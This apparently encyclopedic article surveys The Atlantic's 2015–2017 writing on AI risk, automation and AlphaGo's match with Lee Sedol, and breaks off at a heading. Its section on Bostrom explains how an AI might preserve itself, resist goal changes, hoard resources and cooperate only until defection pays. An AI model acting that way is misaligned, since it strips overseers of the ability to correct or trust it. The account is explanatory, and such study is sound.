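# The Atlantic on AI Risk and Automation, 2015 to 2017

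## The magazine and the AI warnings of 2014 and 2015

*The Atlantic* is an American general-interest magazine founded in 1857. In the mid-2010s it had a monthly print edition and a large website, and its technology, business and science writers covered artificial intelligence (AI). Between 2015 and 2017 they wrote about AI as a possible threat to the human species, about a machine that beat a champion at a game, and about AI as a threat to jobs. The main writers were Derek Thompson, whose 2015 cover story "A World Without Work" was about the threat to jobs; Adrienne LaFrance; Robinson Meyer, who wrote on human extinction; Ian Bogost, a game designer and critic sceptical of much talk about computers; and Christopher Moyer. Nextgov, a news site on government technology, reprinted several of their articles in full, sometimes with a new headline, so the same article can appear under two headlines.

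Automation is the transfer of tasks from people to machines, with or without AI. Technological unemployment is lasting job loss caused by machines replacing labour faster than new work appears. A superintelligence is an intellect that far outperforms humans in virtually all domains. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanently destroying humanity's potential.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, did more than anyone to popularize those last two terms. On 6 March 2012 Ross Andersen (2012) interviewed him for the magazine under the headline "We're Underestimating the Risk of Human Extinction". Bostrom explained why the second half of the definition matters. A permanent worldwide tyranny, with the technology to watch everyone and weed out dissidents, would leave people alive but still count as an existential catastrophe,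 because nobody could ever overthrow it. They discussed several technologies, including synthetic biology and artificial intelligence, and two years later Bostrom published a book about artificial intelligence.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom's *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* came out in Britain on 3 July 2014 and in the United States that September. He had already published its core in a shorter form. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defends two theses about the goals of artificial agents, and the book combines them with a claim about how capable such agents might become.

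Bostrom's first claim was that superintelligence would most likely follow human-level AI surprisingly fast. He did not say when machines would match people, which might take years, most of a century, or longer. One familiar reason to expect such a fast transition is the hypothesis of an intelligence explosion, in which a machine able to improve its own design would quickly surpass human intelligence because each version would be better than the last at designing the next.

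Bostrom next separates intelligence from goals. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, deliberately leaving out wisdom and kindness. On that definition, he argues, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal, meaning one an agent pursues for its own sake. He calls this the orthogonality thesis. His intentionally silly examples are machines that care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, calculating the digits of pi, or making paperclips.

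Bostrom gives more than one reason why a very intelligent being would not necessarily work out what is right and then do it. If David Hume was correct, beliefs alone never move anyone to act, and a separate desire is also needed. Even if Hume was wrong, and moral facts do motivate anyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty needed to grasp them. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who cares about his future pain except when it falls on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be very good at getting what he wants.

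Strange goals become dangerous because a great many final goals, however different, lead through the same intermediate aims. Bostrom calls this instrumental convergence and lists five such aims: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. An agent can usually do more for its goal if it still exists tomorrow, so it has a reason to avoid destruction even if its designers gave it no attachment to life. It also has a reason to stop people from changing its goals, because the old ones would probably go unserved. Even a modest goal can give it a reason to keep acquiring resources. A machine whose goal is to make 32 paperclips could make them, then use more material to check that there really are 32, and then to check the check. Each round is worth less than the one before, but if another round has no downside and the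 machine has nothing better to do, it has no reason to stop.

Together, these claims imply that a superintelligence with a harmless-sounding goal might wipe out humanity without malice, because people could threaten its plans and are made of matter it could use. A record of good behaviour would not show that it was safe. Bostrom argues that a machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will cooperate while this helps it, but will stop once it expects to calculate more digits by doing otherwise.

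These arguments establish less than the newspapers later implied, though much more than science fiction does. The orthogonality thesis is about which minds are possible, not which ones engineers will build. Philosophical Disquisitions' *Bostrom on Superintelligence* (2014), a close reading from the month the book appeared, stressed the same limit, noting that Bostrom supposes programmers *could* give a superintelligence stable and overwhelming final goals and relies on that possibility when he answers critics. In the 2012 paper, he adds that a superintelligence whose goal was to calculate pi would probably be easier to build than a benevolent one, but he offers little defense of this claim. The argument about resources is also strongest for an agent with no serious rivals. Bostrom concedes that the strategic reasoning among several agents of similar power becomes complicated in ways nobody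 fully understands.

The AI systems of the time were far from any of this. The open letter that AI researchers signed in January 2015 listed the field's recent successes as speech recognition, image classification, self-driving vehicles, machine translation, walking robots and question-answering. Many of these had advanced through machine learning, in which software derives its behaviour from data or practice instead of hand-written rules. Each system was built for a particular task, and none could redesign itself. That same month, according to Design News (2015), Bill Gates predicted that within ten years computers would become very good at vision, speech and translation, and robots would be able to pick fruit and move hospital patients.

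### The warnings in order

Several of the best-known warnings came before 2015, and the first came before Bostrom's book. In spring 2014 the physicist Max Tegmark, who had just helped found a volunteer group, the Future of Life Institute, put together an opinion piece with Stephen Hawking, the physicist Frank Wilczek and the AI researcher Stuart Russell. They complained that experts were not taking the danger of runaway AI seriously. In May, James Hamblin, a physician on *The Atlantic*'s staff, asked in "But What Would the End of Humanity Mean for Me?" why such warnings drew so little attention.

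Hamblin's question needs a qualification, because news editors had noticed the physicists' article. The Week's *Why top scientists are so worried about intelligent machines* recounts that CNBC reported it under the headline "Artificial intelligence could end mankind: Hawking." The article had not brought a response from the people who built the systems, and alarming headlines were unlikely to bring one.

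Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, then recommended Bostrom's book on Twitter and called AI "potentially more dangerous than nukes". In a second message he hoped that humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence". A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. Pasick (2014), in *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, reproduced both messages with the date 3 August 2014. Live Science's *Elon Musk* (2014) dates the first to 2 August, perhaps because of a difference in time zones.

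On 24 October Musk took questions at a Massachusetts Institute of Technology conference on aerospace. He said AI was probably "our biggest existential threat" and that he was increasingly inclined to favour national or international oversight. He compared AI developers to the man in the story who is sure he can control the demon he has summoned. Musk had also invested in Vicarious, a company that hoped to build an artificial brain, and had told CNBC in June that he wanted to keep an eye on the field.

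Hawking made his most famous statement about AI risk when the BBC asked him about his new communication system, which Intel had built with SwiftKey software that learned his habits and suggested his next word. He said that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race". AFP's *Hawking warns AI could spell end of human race* (2014) dates the broadcast to Tuesday 2 December 2014. Hawking gave a short version of the intelligence explosion argument, that such a machine would redesign itself ever faster and that people, limited by slow biological evolution, could not compete. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* also quoted a dissenter, Rollo Carpenter, who had created the conversation program Cleverbot. Carpenter expected full AI within a few decades and thought people would stay in charge of it "for a decently long time". But he disagreed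 with Hawking less than the story's framing suggests, since he accepted that nobody could know whether a machine cleverer than us would help us, ignore us or destroy us.

Gates joined in on 28 January 2015 during a question-and-answer session on Reddit, according to Engadget's *Bill Gates doesn't get why we're not worried about super intelligent AI* (2015). Asked how great an existential threat superintelligence would be, he replied that machines would first do many jobs for us without being superintelligent, which should be good "if we manage it well", and that a few decades later their intelligence would be strong enough to be a concern. He wrote that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned. His answer touched on both of the fears that *The Atlantic* would cover over the next two years, job automation and superintelligence.

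These statements carried weight because of who made them, but they contain very little argument. Musk pointed to a book, and Gates offered a timetable. Hawking gave a reason to expect machines to overtake us, but no reason to expect that they would then harm us. Bostrom's two theses supply that reason. Someone who read the warnings only in the news would not have seen the reasoning behind the conclusion, and could fairly have found it absurd.

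### The open letter and its headlines

Between Hawking's interview and Gates's answer came a document of another kind. About 70 researchers met in San Juan, Puerto Rico, on 2 January 2015 for a three-day conference on AI safety. The Future of Life Institute organised it and kept reporters away so that people would speak freely. On Sunday 11 January the institute released Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the 2015 open letter, in which Hawking, Musk and many AI researchers called for research to make AI robust and beneficial. (The institute's website now dates it 28 October 2015, but CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, carries the full text under the January date.)

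The letter is mildly worded. The signatories wrote that AI research is making steady progress and that its potential benefits are huge, with the end of disease and poverty "not unfathomable". They therefore considered it worth studying how to gain those benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". Their one firm demand was that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They did not call for a pause or regulation, or mention extinction. This restraint let people sign who agreed on little else. The signatories included Bostrom, Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, all three founders of DeepMind, and Oren Etzioni, who felt that one-sided coverage of the risks was maligning his field.

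Statt (2015), in *Artificial Intelligence Experts Sign Open Letter to Protect Mankind From Machines*, covered the release for the technology site CNET and opened with "a sociopathic supercomputer that could enslave mankind". BBC News ran the headline "Experts pledge to rein in AI research", though no one had pledged to do that. Within days, Popular Science published a furious reply, *An Open Letter To Everyone Tricked Into Fearing Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which told readers that many journalists "are lying to you". Popular Science complained that neither outlet had quoted anyone who worked on the letter. Reporters had instead used old remarks by Musk and Hawking, neither of them an AI researcher.

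Bart Selman, a Cornell computer scientist who contributed to the letter, told Popular Science that part of its purpose was to calm the public and draw attention to nearer-term problems, such as a lender's software that digs too far into an applicant's personal data. Superintelligence, he said, was "not that big of a worry for us". He doubted that computing power alone could set off an intelligence explosion, because a problem's difficulty can grow much faster than the resources applied to it. He also thought it unclear whether computers would ever be great programmers or great mathematicians, and suspected that the barriers might be fundamental. His doubt about programming and mathematics now looks mistaken, because AI systems have since become very good at both.

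Popular Science was right about the headlines but went too far the other way about the letter. CSER (2015) announced that on 15 January Musk gave the institute $10 million for research grants, most of it for technical work on AI and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. Popular Science then added a note to its article conceding that it had underplayed the institute's interest in superintelligence, which had its own section in the research document attached to the letter. The grants were fairly sober. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that they went to 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under "meaningful human control".

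Selman was also closer to Bostrom than either side of the quarrel noticed. He wanted to be sure that systems with high-level goals would not reach them in dramatically unexpected ways. Bostrom's paperclip example raises much the same worry, but with a superintelligence and on a cosmic scale.

People could sign the letter without sharing Hawking's view. Eric Horvitz, the head of Microsoft Research, signed it and publicly rejected that view. HuffPost UK's *Microsoft Research Chief Says AI Is No Threat* quoted him on the idea that people might lose control of certain kinds of intelligence: "I fundamentally don't think that's going to happen."

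### Thirty years of The New York Times

Horvitz then helped measure how far the fear had spread. For *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, Fast and Horvitz (2016) collected every article that *The New York Times* published from January 1986 to mid-2016, more than three million in all. They extracted the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", a little over 8,000 in total. Three paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, rated each paragraph for its relevance to AI and its optimism or pessimism, and marked which hopes and concerns from a list appeared in it.

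Coverage of AI fell after 1987, when the field lost much of its support in an AI winter, and reached its low point in 1995. It rose steeply from late 2009. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one throughout the thirty years, including during the recent boom. But the share of AI articles that mentioned losing control of AI more than tripled from its level in the 1980s. Fear for jobs rose sharply in the last years of the period while hopeful talk about work became rarer, and hopes for medicine and education grew.

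The tripling starts from a very low base, as Fast and Horvitz counted only 231 mentions of loss of control in the whole thirty years. They also counted a paragraph as a mention if even one worker ticked it, because they feared missing too many. When they checked this rule on military uses of AI, about a fifth of the paragraphs it caught were false alarms. Requiring two ticks removed the false alarms but lost about four in ten of the genuine cases. Mentions probably did rise, since a classifier built from the *Times* data found a similar trend in Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, but the size of the increase is less certain.

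Fast and Horvitz read the trend as a sign that more of the public believed dangerous AI might come soon. A newspaper count cannot quite show that. Some of the increase is the *Times* reporting the warnings, since one of the passages they quote, from 2015, is about why Musk and Hawking were worried. They also did not count magazines, where a single long essay may reach more readers than a month of short news items. But their figures do show that, at least in the country's best-known newspaper, the alarm of 2014 and 2015 was a growing minority theme in coverage that stayed mostly cheerful about AI, rather than the full panic that Popular Science suggested.

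## How Atlantic writers answered the warnings

Searches found no *Atlantic* review of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and no essay in the magazine, from the book's publication to the end of 2015, that took up the warnings of Musk, Hawking and Gates. (Hamblin's piece about the physicists' article came out before the book.) The magazine had, however, already published Andersen's interview with Bostrom. In the edited text, *Human Extinction*, Bostrom (2012) said that the biggest existential risks come from technologies people might yet develop, including machine intelligence, and that natural dangers were unlikely to kill everyone within a century.

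*The New Yorker* gave Bostrom much more room in *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (issue of 23 November 2015), a long profile that opens with the surprising success of his "dense meditation" as a best-seller. Conn (2015), in *From The New Yorker*, recommended the profile to readers of the Future of Life Institute's website for its background on Bostrom and on the risks and opportunities of AI.

*The Atlantic*'s writers took up the subject a few months later and less directly. Between March 2016 and July 2017, they asked what a robot is, how likely human extinction is, whether the term "artificial intelligence" means anything, and why Musk was quarrelling with Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook.

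### Robots, bodies and control

LaFrance's "What Is a Robot?" appeared in March 2016. In the full reprint, Nextgov's *What Exactly is a Robot?* (2016), her history starts with Eric Robot, which looked like a suit of armour with light bulbs for eyes and drew a crowd to the Royal Horticultural Hall in London in 1928. Eric ran on two 12-volt motors with belts and pulleys. It later went to New York, where it told an audience that it was "impressed by your tall buildings and compressed by your subways". Its inventor, Captain William H. Richards, insisted that it spoke by itself. The robotics writer Reuben Hoggett thinks Richards more likely had a hidden helper or used radio. Hidden operators had fooled audiences before. Ajeeb, a chess-playing automaton popular in New York in the 1880s, had a man called Peter Hill inside it, and a woman once stabbed him through its mouth with a hatpin.

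The word "robot" comes from *R.U.R.*, Karel Čapek's 1921 play about a worldwide war between robots and people. By the end of the 1920s, people used it for almost any machine that did a person's job, calling a cigarette dispenser a "robot salesman" and a gyrocompass a "robot navigator". The association with war also lasted. Christopher Atkeson, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, told LaFrance that the *Terminator* films had had a tremendous impact and that their killer robot misrepresented real ones. This is the closest LaFrance comes to the warnings of 2014 and 2015, and she does not mention Bostrom, Hawking or Musk. Atkeson's point is a sound objection to the films but not to Bostrom's argument, because Bostrom's paperclip maker needs neither a robot body nor ill will to be dangerous.

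Roboticists disagreed about what counts as a robot. Many told LaFrance that a robot must have a body. Kate Darling, who studied robot ethics at the MIT Media Lab, counted algorithms as bots but not robots, and Hadas Kress-Gazit of Cornell said a robot must be able to create physical motion in its surroundings. That definition still covers many machines, and Alonzo Kelly of Carnegie Mellon was willing to call a washing machine a robot. The hosts of the podcast *Robot or Not?* were stricter. They accepted the Roomba vacuum cleaner because it does its job without further direction once turned on, but rejected drones and the voice assistant Siri. Andrew Moore, the dean of computer science at Carnegie Mellon, thought a body mattered less than whether engineers had designed the system to look after itself.

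In 2013, the law professor Neil Richards and the computer scientist William Smart had proposed defining a robot as something people have built that shows "both physical and mental agency" without being a living thing. They also warned that as machines become more sophisticated, people find it harder to see the connection between a programmer's command and what the machine does, and may mistake its behaviour for free will. Richards and Smart called this the android fallacy. They feared that legislators who made this mistake would write laws about a robot's form instead of its function.

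An experiment by Darling suggests that a few invented facts can change how people treat a robot. She asked participants to watch small cockroach-shaped robots and then smash them with a mallet. She first told some participants that the robot was named Frank, that his favourite colour was red, and that he had been playing with some other bugs. Those participants were more likely to hesitate, though LaFrance gives no figures for the size of the effect.

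LaFrance concludes that the definition matters less than who is in control, and that people hand over control gradually. John Markoff, a technology reporter at *The New York Times*, told her about a generation who follow algorithms' recommendations on where to eat and whom to date, and who never ask whose interests the algorithms serve. LaFrance also cites the Oxford estimate that computers could take over almost half of all jobs, and imagines a future in which a robot car could drive you safely to work but robots have already taken your job. She fears that people may be unable to say how much control they want to give up until power has shifted "irreversibly".

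Bostrom's loss of control requires a machine that has its own goals and resists correction, while LaFrance's requires only convenience and was much easier to observe in 2016. But LaFrance never explains why the shift should be irreversible. Someone who lets an app choose restaurants can stop. The shift would be permanent only if something prevented people from reversing it, perhaps their dependence on the system or the power of the company that owns it.

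Later developments have supported her doubts about the importance of bodies. Many of the most capable AI systems of 2026 are software agents that carry out long tasks on computers with little supervision. Darling's rule would class them as bots and leave them out of the discussion, but Moore's question about autonomy applies to them directly.

### A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction

On 29 April 2016 Robinson Meyer published "Human Extinction Isn't That Unlikely", an article about a new report. *Global Catastrophic Risks 2016* (Cotton-Barratt, Farquhar and colleagues, 2016) called for action on dangers that could kill a tenth of humanity or more. Four of its five authors belonged to the Global Priorities Project in Oxford and the fifth to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute.

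*Human Extinction isn't that Unlikely*, a reprint on the Lebanese news site Naharnet, preserves the original version of Meyer's article. His most striking claim was that the average American is more than five times as likely to die in a human extinction event as in a car crash. He compared the risk of dying in a crash, which is one in 9,395 each year (about 0.01 percent) and one in 120 over a lifetime, with an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. He took the extinction figure to be an estimate from the Stern Review, the British government's report on the economics of climate change.

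If humanity has a 0.1 percent chance of dying out in any year, it has a 99.9 percent chance of getting through that year. To survive a century it must do so a hundred times running. If the risk is the same each year, the chance of that is 0.999 multiplied by itself a hundred times, or about 0.905. The chance of extinction within the century is the remainder:

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 0.095, or 9.5 percent.

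The comparison with car crashes has to use the extinction risk over a lifetime instead of a century. At the annual rate, a one-in-120 risk of a fatal crash accumulates over about 79 years. The extinction risk over the same period would be about 7.6 percent, roughly nine times as high, so "more than five times" was if anything cautious. Geier (2016), in *Don’t Worry About Car Crashes*, repeated the claim for Fortune on 4 May but wrongly converted one in 120 to 1.2 percent instead of 0.83 percent.

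The multiplication was correct, but the 0.1 percent was a modeling assumption, not an estimate. An economist who adds up the costs of climate change over centuries has to decide how much to count harm to people not yet born. Stern rejected the view that they count for less merely because they come later. He discounted their interests slightly for one reason, which was that some catastrophe might wipe out humanity before they were born. The 0.1 percent represented that possibility in his model.

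Sandman (2016), in *Car Crashes and Mass Extinction Events*, traced how the assumption came to be presented as a finding. Peter Sandman, a risk communication specialist, was replying to a journalist who wanted to cover the affair for Bloomberg, which did not run her article. According to Sandman, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues wrote that the Stern Review "suggested" a 0.1 percent chance, which was accurate but misleading. A full-page pull-quote in their report then called the figure an "estimate". Sandman thought Meyer, who made the figure the centrepiece of his article, had almost certainly not checked the Stern Review.

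A scathing critique on Tumblr exposed the mistake within days. Cook (2016), in *The end is nigh!*, attributes it to a mathematician, who concluded that Bostrom's institute "seems very confused re: the future of humanity". The Global Priorities Project published an erratum that accepted the criticism and linked to it, and got *The Atlantic* to correct the article. The magazine admitted in a note that the first version had presented "an economic modeling assumption" as "a vetted scholarly estimate". But the note misstated the assumption as a ".01 chance" of extinction per year. As Sandman pointed out, 0.1 percent is .001. At .01 a year, humanity would have a 63 percent chance of dying out within a century.

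Sandman thought the error did little damage to the main point. Sebastian Farquhar, who co-wrote the report, had explained that point to Meyer by comparing precautions to seat belts, which people wear on journeys they fully expect to survive. That argument does hold even if extinction is much less likely. The error matters more for the headline. The two risks would be equal if the chance of extinction were one in 9,395 a year, or about 1.1 percent a century. Nobody knows whether the true figure is above or below that, because statisticians have no record of human extinctions to count, as they do for car crashes.

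AI is only a small part of the article. Meyer wrote that the report placed climate change and nuclear war far above the other dangers. He listed AI, engineered pandemics and geo-engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) among the "mostly notional threats". Other journalists described the report's ranking differently. According to ScienceAlert, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues considered nuclear war and pandemics, natural or engineered, the most likely catastrophes of the next five years. They placed climate change, AI and geo-engineering in the next group, and asteroids and supervolcanoes below that. Gizmodo Australia reported the same grouping.

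Meyer was not writing only about the next five years, which may explain part of the difference. Still, "notional" fits badly with the report's statement, which he quotes, that few people just after the Second World War could have known that climate change, biotechnology and AI "would come to pose such a significant threat". The general remedies Farquhar suggested to him were food sources that need little sunlight and an official to represent future generations. The first would help after a volcanic eruption or a nuclear war but do nothing about a superintelligence.

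Sandman's reply also helps answer the question Hamblin asked in 2014, why warnings of extinction drew so little attention. Sandman argued that some people deny the danger because they find the fear unbearable, while others round very small odds down to zero. Many more see nothing they could do and do not feel responsible for acting. A driver who worries about crashing can slow down, but Sandman doubted that most people could name anything comparable to do about an AI takeover.

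### Whether "artificial intelligence" means anything

In March 2017, Ian Bogost argued that most of what companies and journalists called AI was ordinary software. Nextgov reprinted his article in full as *‘Artificial Intelligence’ Has Become Meaningless*. His examples included Perspective, a machine-learning system that Google funded to identify toxic comments, which simple typos could fool. A "Tennis Club AI" was a better line sensor that used off-the-shelf computer vision. Facebook's AI for detecting suicidal posts was a pattern-matching filter that flagged posts for human staff. When Twitter began hiding posts from blocked, muted and new accounts, some commentators credited its AI, but Bogost thought the change was little more than extra clauses in a database query.

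Bogost asked Charles Isbell, an AI researcher and his colleague at Georgia Tech, what should count as AI. Isbell first answered, "Making computers act like they do in the movies." He then said that a system must learn over time in response to changes in its environment, and that what it learns must be interesting enough that people need some effort to learn it. A robot that assembles cars by repeating the same movements fails the second test. Bogost saw merit both in reserving the term for machines that meet Isbell's standard and in dropping it, as the Stanford computer scientist Jerry Kaplan had suggested. He thought reserving it could remind people that "today's computer systems are nothing special".

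Jim Davies, a Georgia Tech graduate who liked Bogost and had cited his research, thought Bogost had "got this one wrong". In *The "Artificial Intelligence" Name is Doing Just Fine, Thank You*, Davies wrote that listing AI systems that work badly is like claiming "painting" is meaningless because there are bad paintings. He also thought Bogost contradicted himself in dismissing Facebook's filter, because Bogost can say that pattern matching is not a real AI technique only if he knows what the real ones are, in which case the term means something. Davies added that the tennis sensor's off-the-shelf vision came from sixty years of AI research. He argued that Isbell's second criterion would exclude large parts of the field, because people learn to see, move and speak without effort.

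Davies agreed that AI is a hodge-podge of methods, but replied that medicine is too, since it includes both talk therapy and radiation treatment. He also cited games, Bogost's own subject, which Ludwig Wittgenstein had used to argue that most words have no strict definition and apply to things that share a family resemblance.

Davies has the stronger argument about the term "AI," although his comparison with painting answers only some of the examples. Perspective was flawed but still AI, just as a bad painting is still a painting. But Twitter's filters, as Bogost describes them, were not AI at all, even though people called them that. Davies partly concedes this when he says that people abuse the term to sell things.

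Neither of them discusses whether a future system might be dangerous. Bogost's article gives no reason not to worry, though a reader could easily take it as one. Bostrom's reasoning does not depend on the term "AI". Bogost also quotes the bot author Allison Parrish, who says the term really means "a computer program someone wrote". That is only half true of machine learning, because the people who write the learning program may not be able to predict the behaviour that results.

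"Nothing special" fairly described much of what was called AI in 2017, but it no longer does. AI systems now prove theorems that had defeated mathematicians for decades, and they write most of the code at the leading AI companies. Both skills take people considerable effort to learn. Isbell's first criterion is now the harder one to meet, because companies usually fix a model's parameters before releasing it, and the model then learns little that lasts until they train the next version.

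### What Musk and Zuckerberg stood to gain

In July 2017 Bogost wrote directly about one of the warnings. Musk had asked a meeting of American state governors for early regulation of AI, complaining that people would not know how to react until they saw robots "going down the street killing people". In a live Facebook broadcast, Zuckerberg called Musk a naysayer and described such talk as "pretty irresponsible". Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's understanding of AI was limited. In his article, which Nextgov reprinted in full as *Why Zuckerberg and Musk Are Fighting About the Robot Future* (2017), Bogost argues that the two men were protecting their personal brands rather than debating ideas.

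In Bogost's account, Musk's brand was that of Tony Stark, the Marvel inventor and industrialist who becomes Iron Man. Musk's companies made rockets, electric cars and tunnels, and a threat to the whole species would call for engineering on that scale. Zuckerberg's business was words and pictures on screens. He had billions of users and millions of advertisers who wanted to reach them, and fear of computers might drive the users away.

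The explanation works well for Zuckerberg but less well for Musk, who was also promoting self-driving cars and whose company could have lost money if the public came to fear AI or governments restricted it. If Musk had been cheerful about AI, Bogost could have used the cars to explain that too. Because the theory would have explained either opinion, it does little to explain why Musk held the one he did. Hawking also gave much the same warning, and he had no car or rocket company to promote.

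Even if Bogost was right about both men, a claim can be true when the person making it has a motive. Bogost had good reason to discount what Musk and Zuckerberg said, because neither offered much beyond his word in this exchange. But he could have looked for an argument that didn't depend on trusting either of them, such as the one in Bostrom's book, which Musk had publicly recommended in August 2014. Bogost doesn't mention Bostrom or the book, and he gives no reasons of his own for thinking the danger is small.

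By 2025 AI companies were openly discussing the machines Bostrom had written about. An AI researcher interviewed for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025) complained that the companies talk about building superintelligence, while most people want tools they can control, for curing cancer or preventing traffic accidents. The researcher called superintelligence a new and smarter "species" and compared its position over us to ours over tigers. Richards and Smart might have objected to the word "species", but the complaint was about what the companies said they wanted to build.

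In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Musk, who by then had an AI company of his own, backed the call. Amodei outlined legislation in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. According to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026), David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry was shaping the rules for its own benefit. His objection is close to Bogost's complaint about Musk but more precise, because anyone can read the proposals and work out who would gain from them. Whether the models are dangerous enough to need such rules is a separate question that depends on evidence about the models.

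## AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol

In March 2016, the computer program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go. DeepMind, a London company owned by Google, had built the program. *The Atlantic* published Christopher Moyer's account of the match that month and, in October 2017, Dawn Chan's article about a successor that learned without human examples. Bogost's complaint that much so-called AI was ordinary software does not apply to AlphaGo, which learned its skill from examples and practice and made moves that experts struggled to explain.

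### Why Go was hard for computers

Go players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Once placed, stones don't move, and they come off the board only if the opponent surrounds them completely. The player with more territory wins. In *AlphaGo*, DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis (2016), wrote that the game has more than 40 million players and that they rely mainly on "intuition and feel".

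In principle, a computer could play perfectly by following every line of play to its end. If each position offers b legal moves and a game lasts d moves, there are roughly b^d lines to follow. DeepMind's researchers Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, put b at about 35 and d at about 80 for chess, against 250 and 150 for Go:

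Chess: 35^80 ≈ 10^123

Go: 250^150 ≈ 10^360

Go also has about 2 × 10^170 legal board positions, while estimates for chess are below 10^50.

Go's size only partly explains why it was harder for computers than chess. No computer can search all of chess either, yet IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. Deep Blue looked a limited number of moves ahead and scored the positions it reached with a formula written by its engineers. Nobody had found a good enough formula for Go, where all stones are alike and the value of each depends on the stones around it. The best Go programs instead played each position out to the end many times with quick, partly random moves, and counted how often each side won. These trial games, called rollouts, had brought Go programs up to the level of a strong amateur.

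### How AlphaGo chose a move

AlphaGo had to consider fewer moves at each turn and judge positions more accurately, so it used a neural network for each job. A neural network is a program with a very large number of adjustable weights, which training changes little by little to improve the output.

DeepMind first trained a "policy network" to imitate human players. Silver and colleagues gave it about 30 million positions from games between strong players on an online server, and adjusted it to assign a high probability to the move the human had chosen. On positions it had not been trained on, the move it rated most likely matched the human's 57 percent of the time, compared with 44 percent for the best result from other research groups.

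A copy of this network then played against earlier versions of itself. After each game, the training made the winner's moves more likely and the loser's less likely. The improved copy won more than 80 percent of its games against the original. Without looking ahead, it also won 85 percent of its games against Pachi, the strongest open-source Go program, which ran 100,000 simulations per move.

The second network, the "value network", predicted the winner from a board position. When the researchers trained it on complete human games, it memorised the results instead of learning to judge positions, because neighbouring positions in a game differ by one stone but share a result. They solved this by having the policy networks play about 30 million games and taking only one position from each.

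During a match, AlphaGo combined the networks in a tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and follows a path of moves and replies. At every step it takes the move with the highest value of

Q + u, where u is proportional to P / (1 + N).

Q is the average result of earlier simulations that went through the move, P is the probability that the policy network gave it, and N is the number of times the search has already tried it. Suppose the network gives one move a probability of 40 percent and the search has tried it 39 times. Leaving out the constant of proportionality, its bonus u is 0.4 / (1 + 39), or 0.01. An untried move with a probability of 5 percent has a bonus of 0.05. The search will try the less likely move next unless the first move's Q is higher by more than 0.04.

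At the end of the path, AlphaGo evaluates the position with the value network and with one fast rollout, averages the two results, and updates Q for every move along the path. When time runs out, it plays the move it has tried most often. The version that averaged both evaluations won at least 95 percent of its games against versions that used only one.

The human games remained useful even after AlphaGo had trained by playing itself. Its search worked better with moves proposed by the original network, trained to imitate human players, than with moves from the stronger version improved through self-play. Silver and colleagues suspected that this was because people consider a varied set of promising moves, while the improved version concentrated on a single best one.

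AlphaGo won 494 of 495 games against other programs. In October 2015 it beat Fan Hui, the European champion, 5–0 in formal games, though Fan won two of five faster, informal games. No program had previously beaten a professional on a full board without a handicap, and experts had expected this to take at least another decade.

### Five games in Seoul

Lee was 33 and had won 18 international titles. He had seen AlphaGo's games against Fan and expected to win 5–0 or 4–1. But DeepMind had since enlarged both networks and retrained the value network on games that the full program, including its search, played against itself. Scientific American's *AI Computer Wins First Match against Master Go Champion* (2016) reported that Lee lost the opening game on 9 March.

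| Game | Date in March 2016 | AlphaGo's colour | Moves | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | White | 186 | AlphaGo |
| 2 | 10 | Black | 211 | AlphaGo |
| 3 | 12 | White | 176 | AlphaGo |
| 4 | 13 | Black | 180 | Lee |
| 5 | 15 | White | 280 | AlphaGo |

The most famous move of the match was AlphaGo's move 37 in game two, a "shoulder hit" (a stone placed diagonally next to an opponent's stone) in a position where professionals did not play one. Fan Hui said he had never seen a human play it and called it beautiful. A network that only imitated people would have been unlikely to choose such a move. AlphaGo could choose it because its search tries some moves to which the policy network gives a low probability, and explores them further if the results are good.

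In game four, Lee forced an all-or-nothing fight and played move 78, which people came to call the "Hand of God". AlphaGo had not accounted for it. Its position collapsed over the following moves, and it began playing moves that lost points before it resigned. Its training probably explains those moves. Silver and colleagues had rewarded it only for winning, whatever the margin, so it was not trained to keep the score close when it was losing.

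Lee nearly won a second game. The last report in *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge* (Hassabis, 2016) describes game five as close until the very end, after an early move by AlphaGo that looked like a mistake.

### Moyer's account

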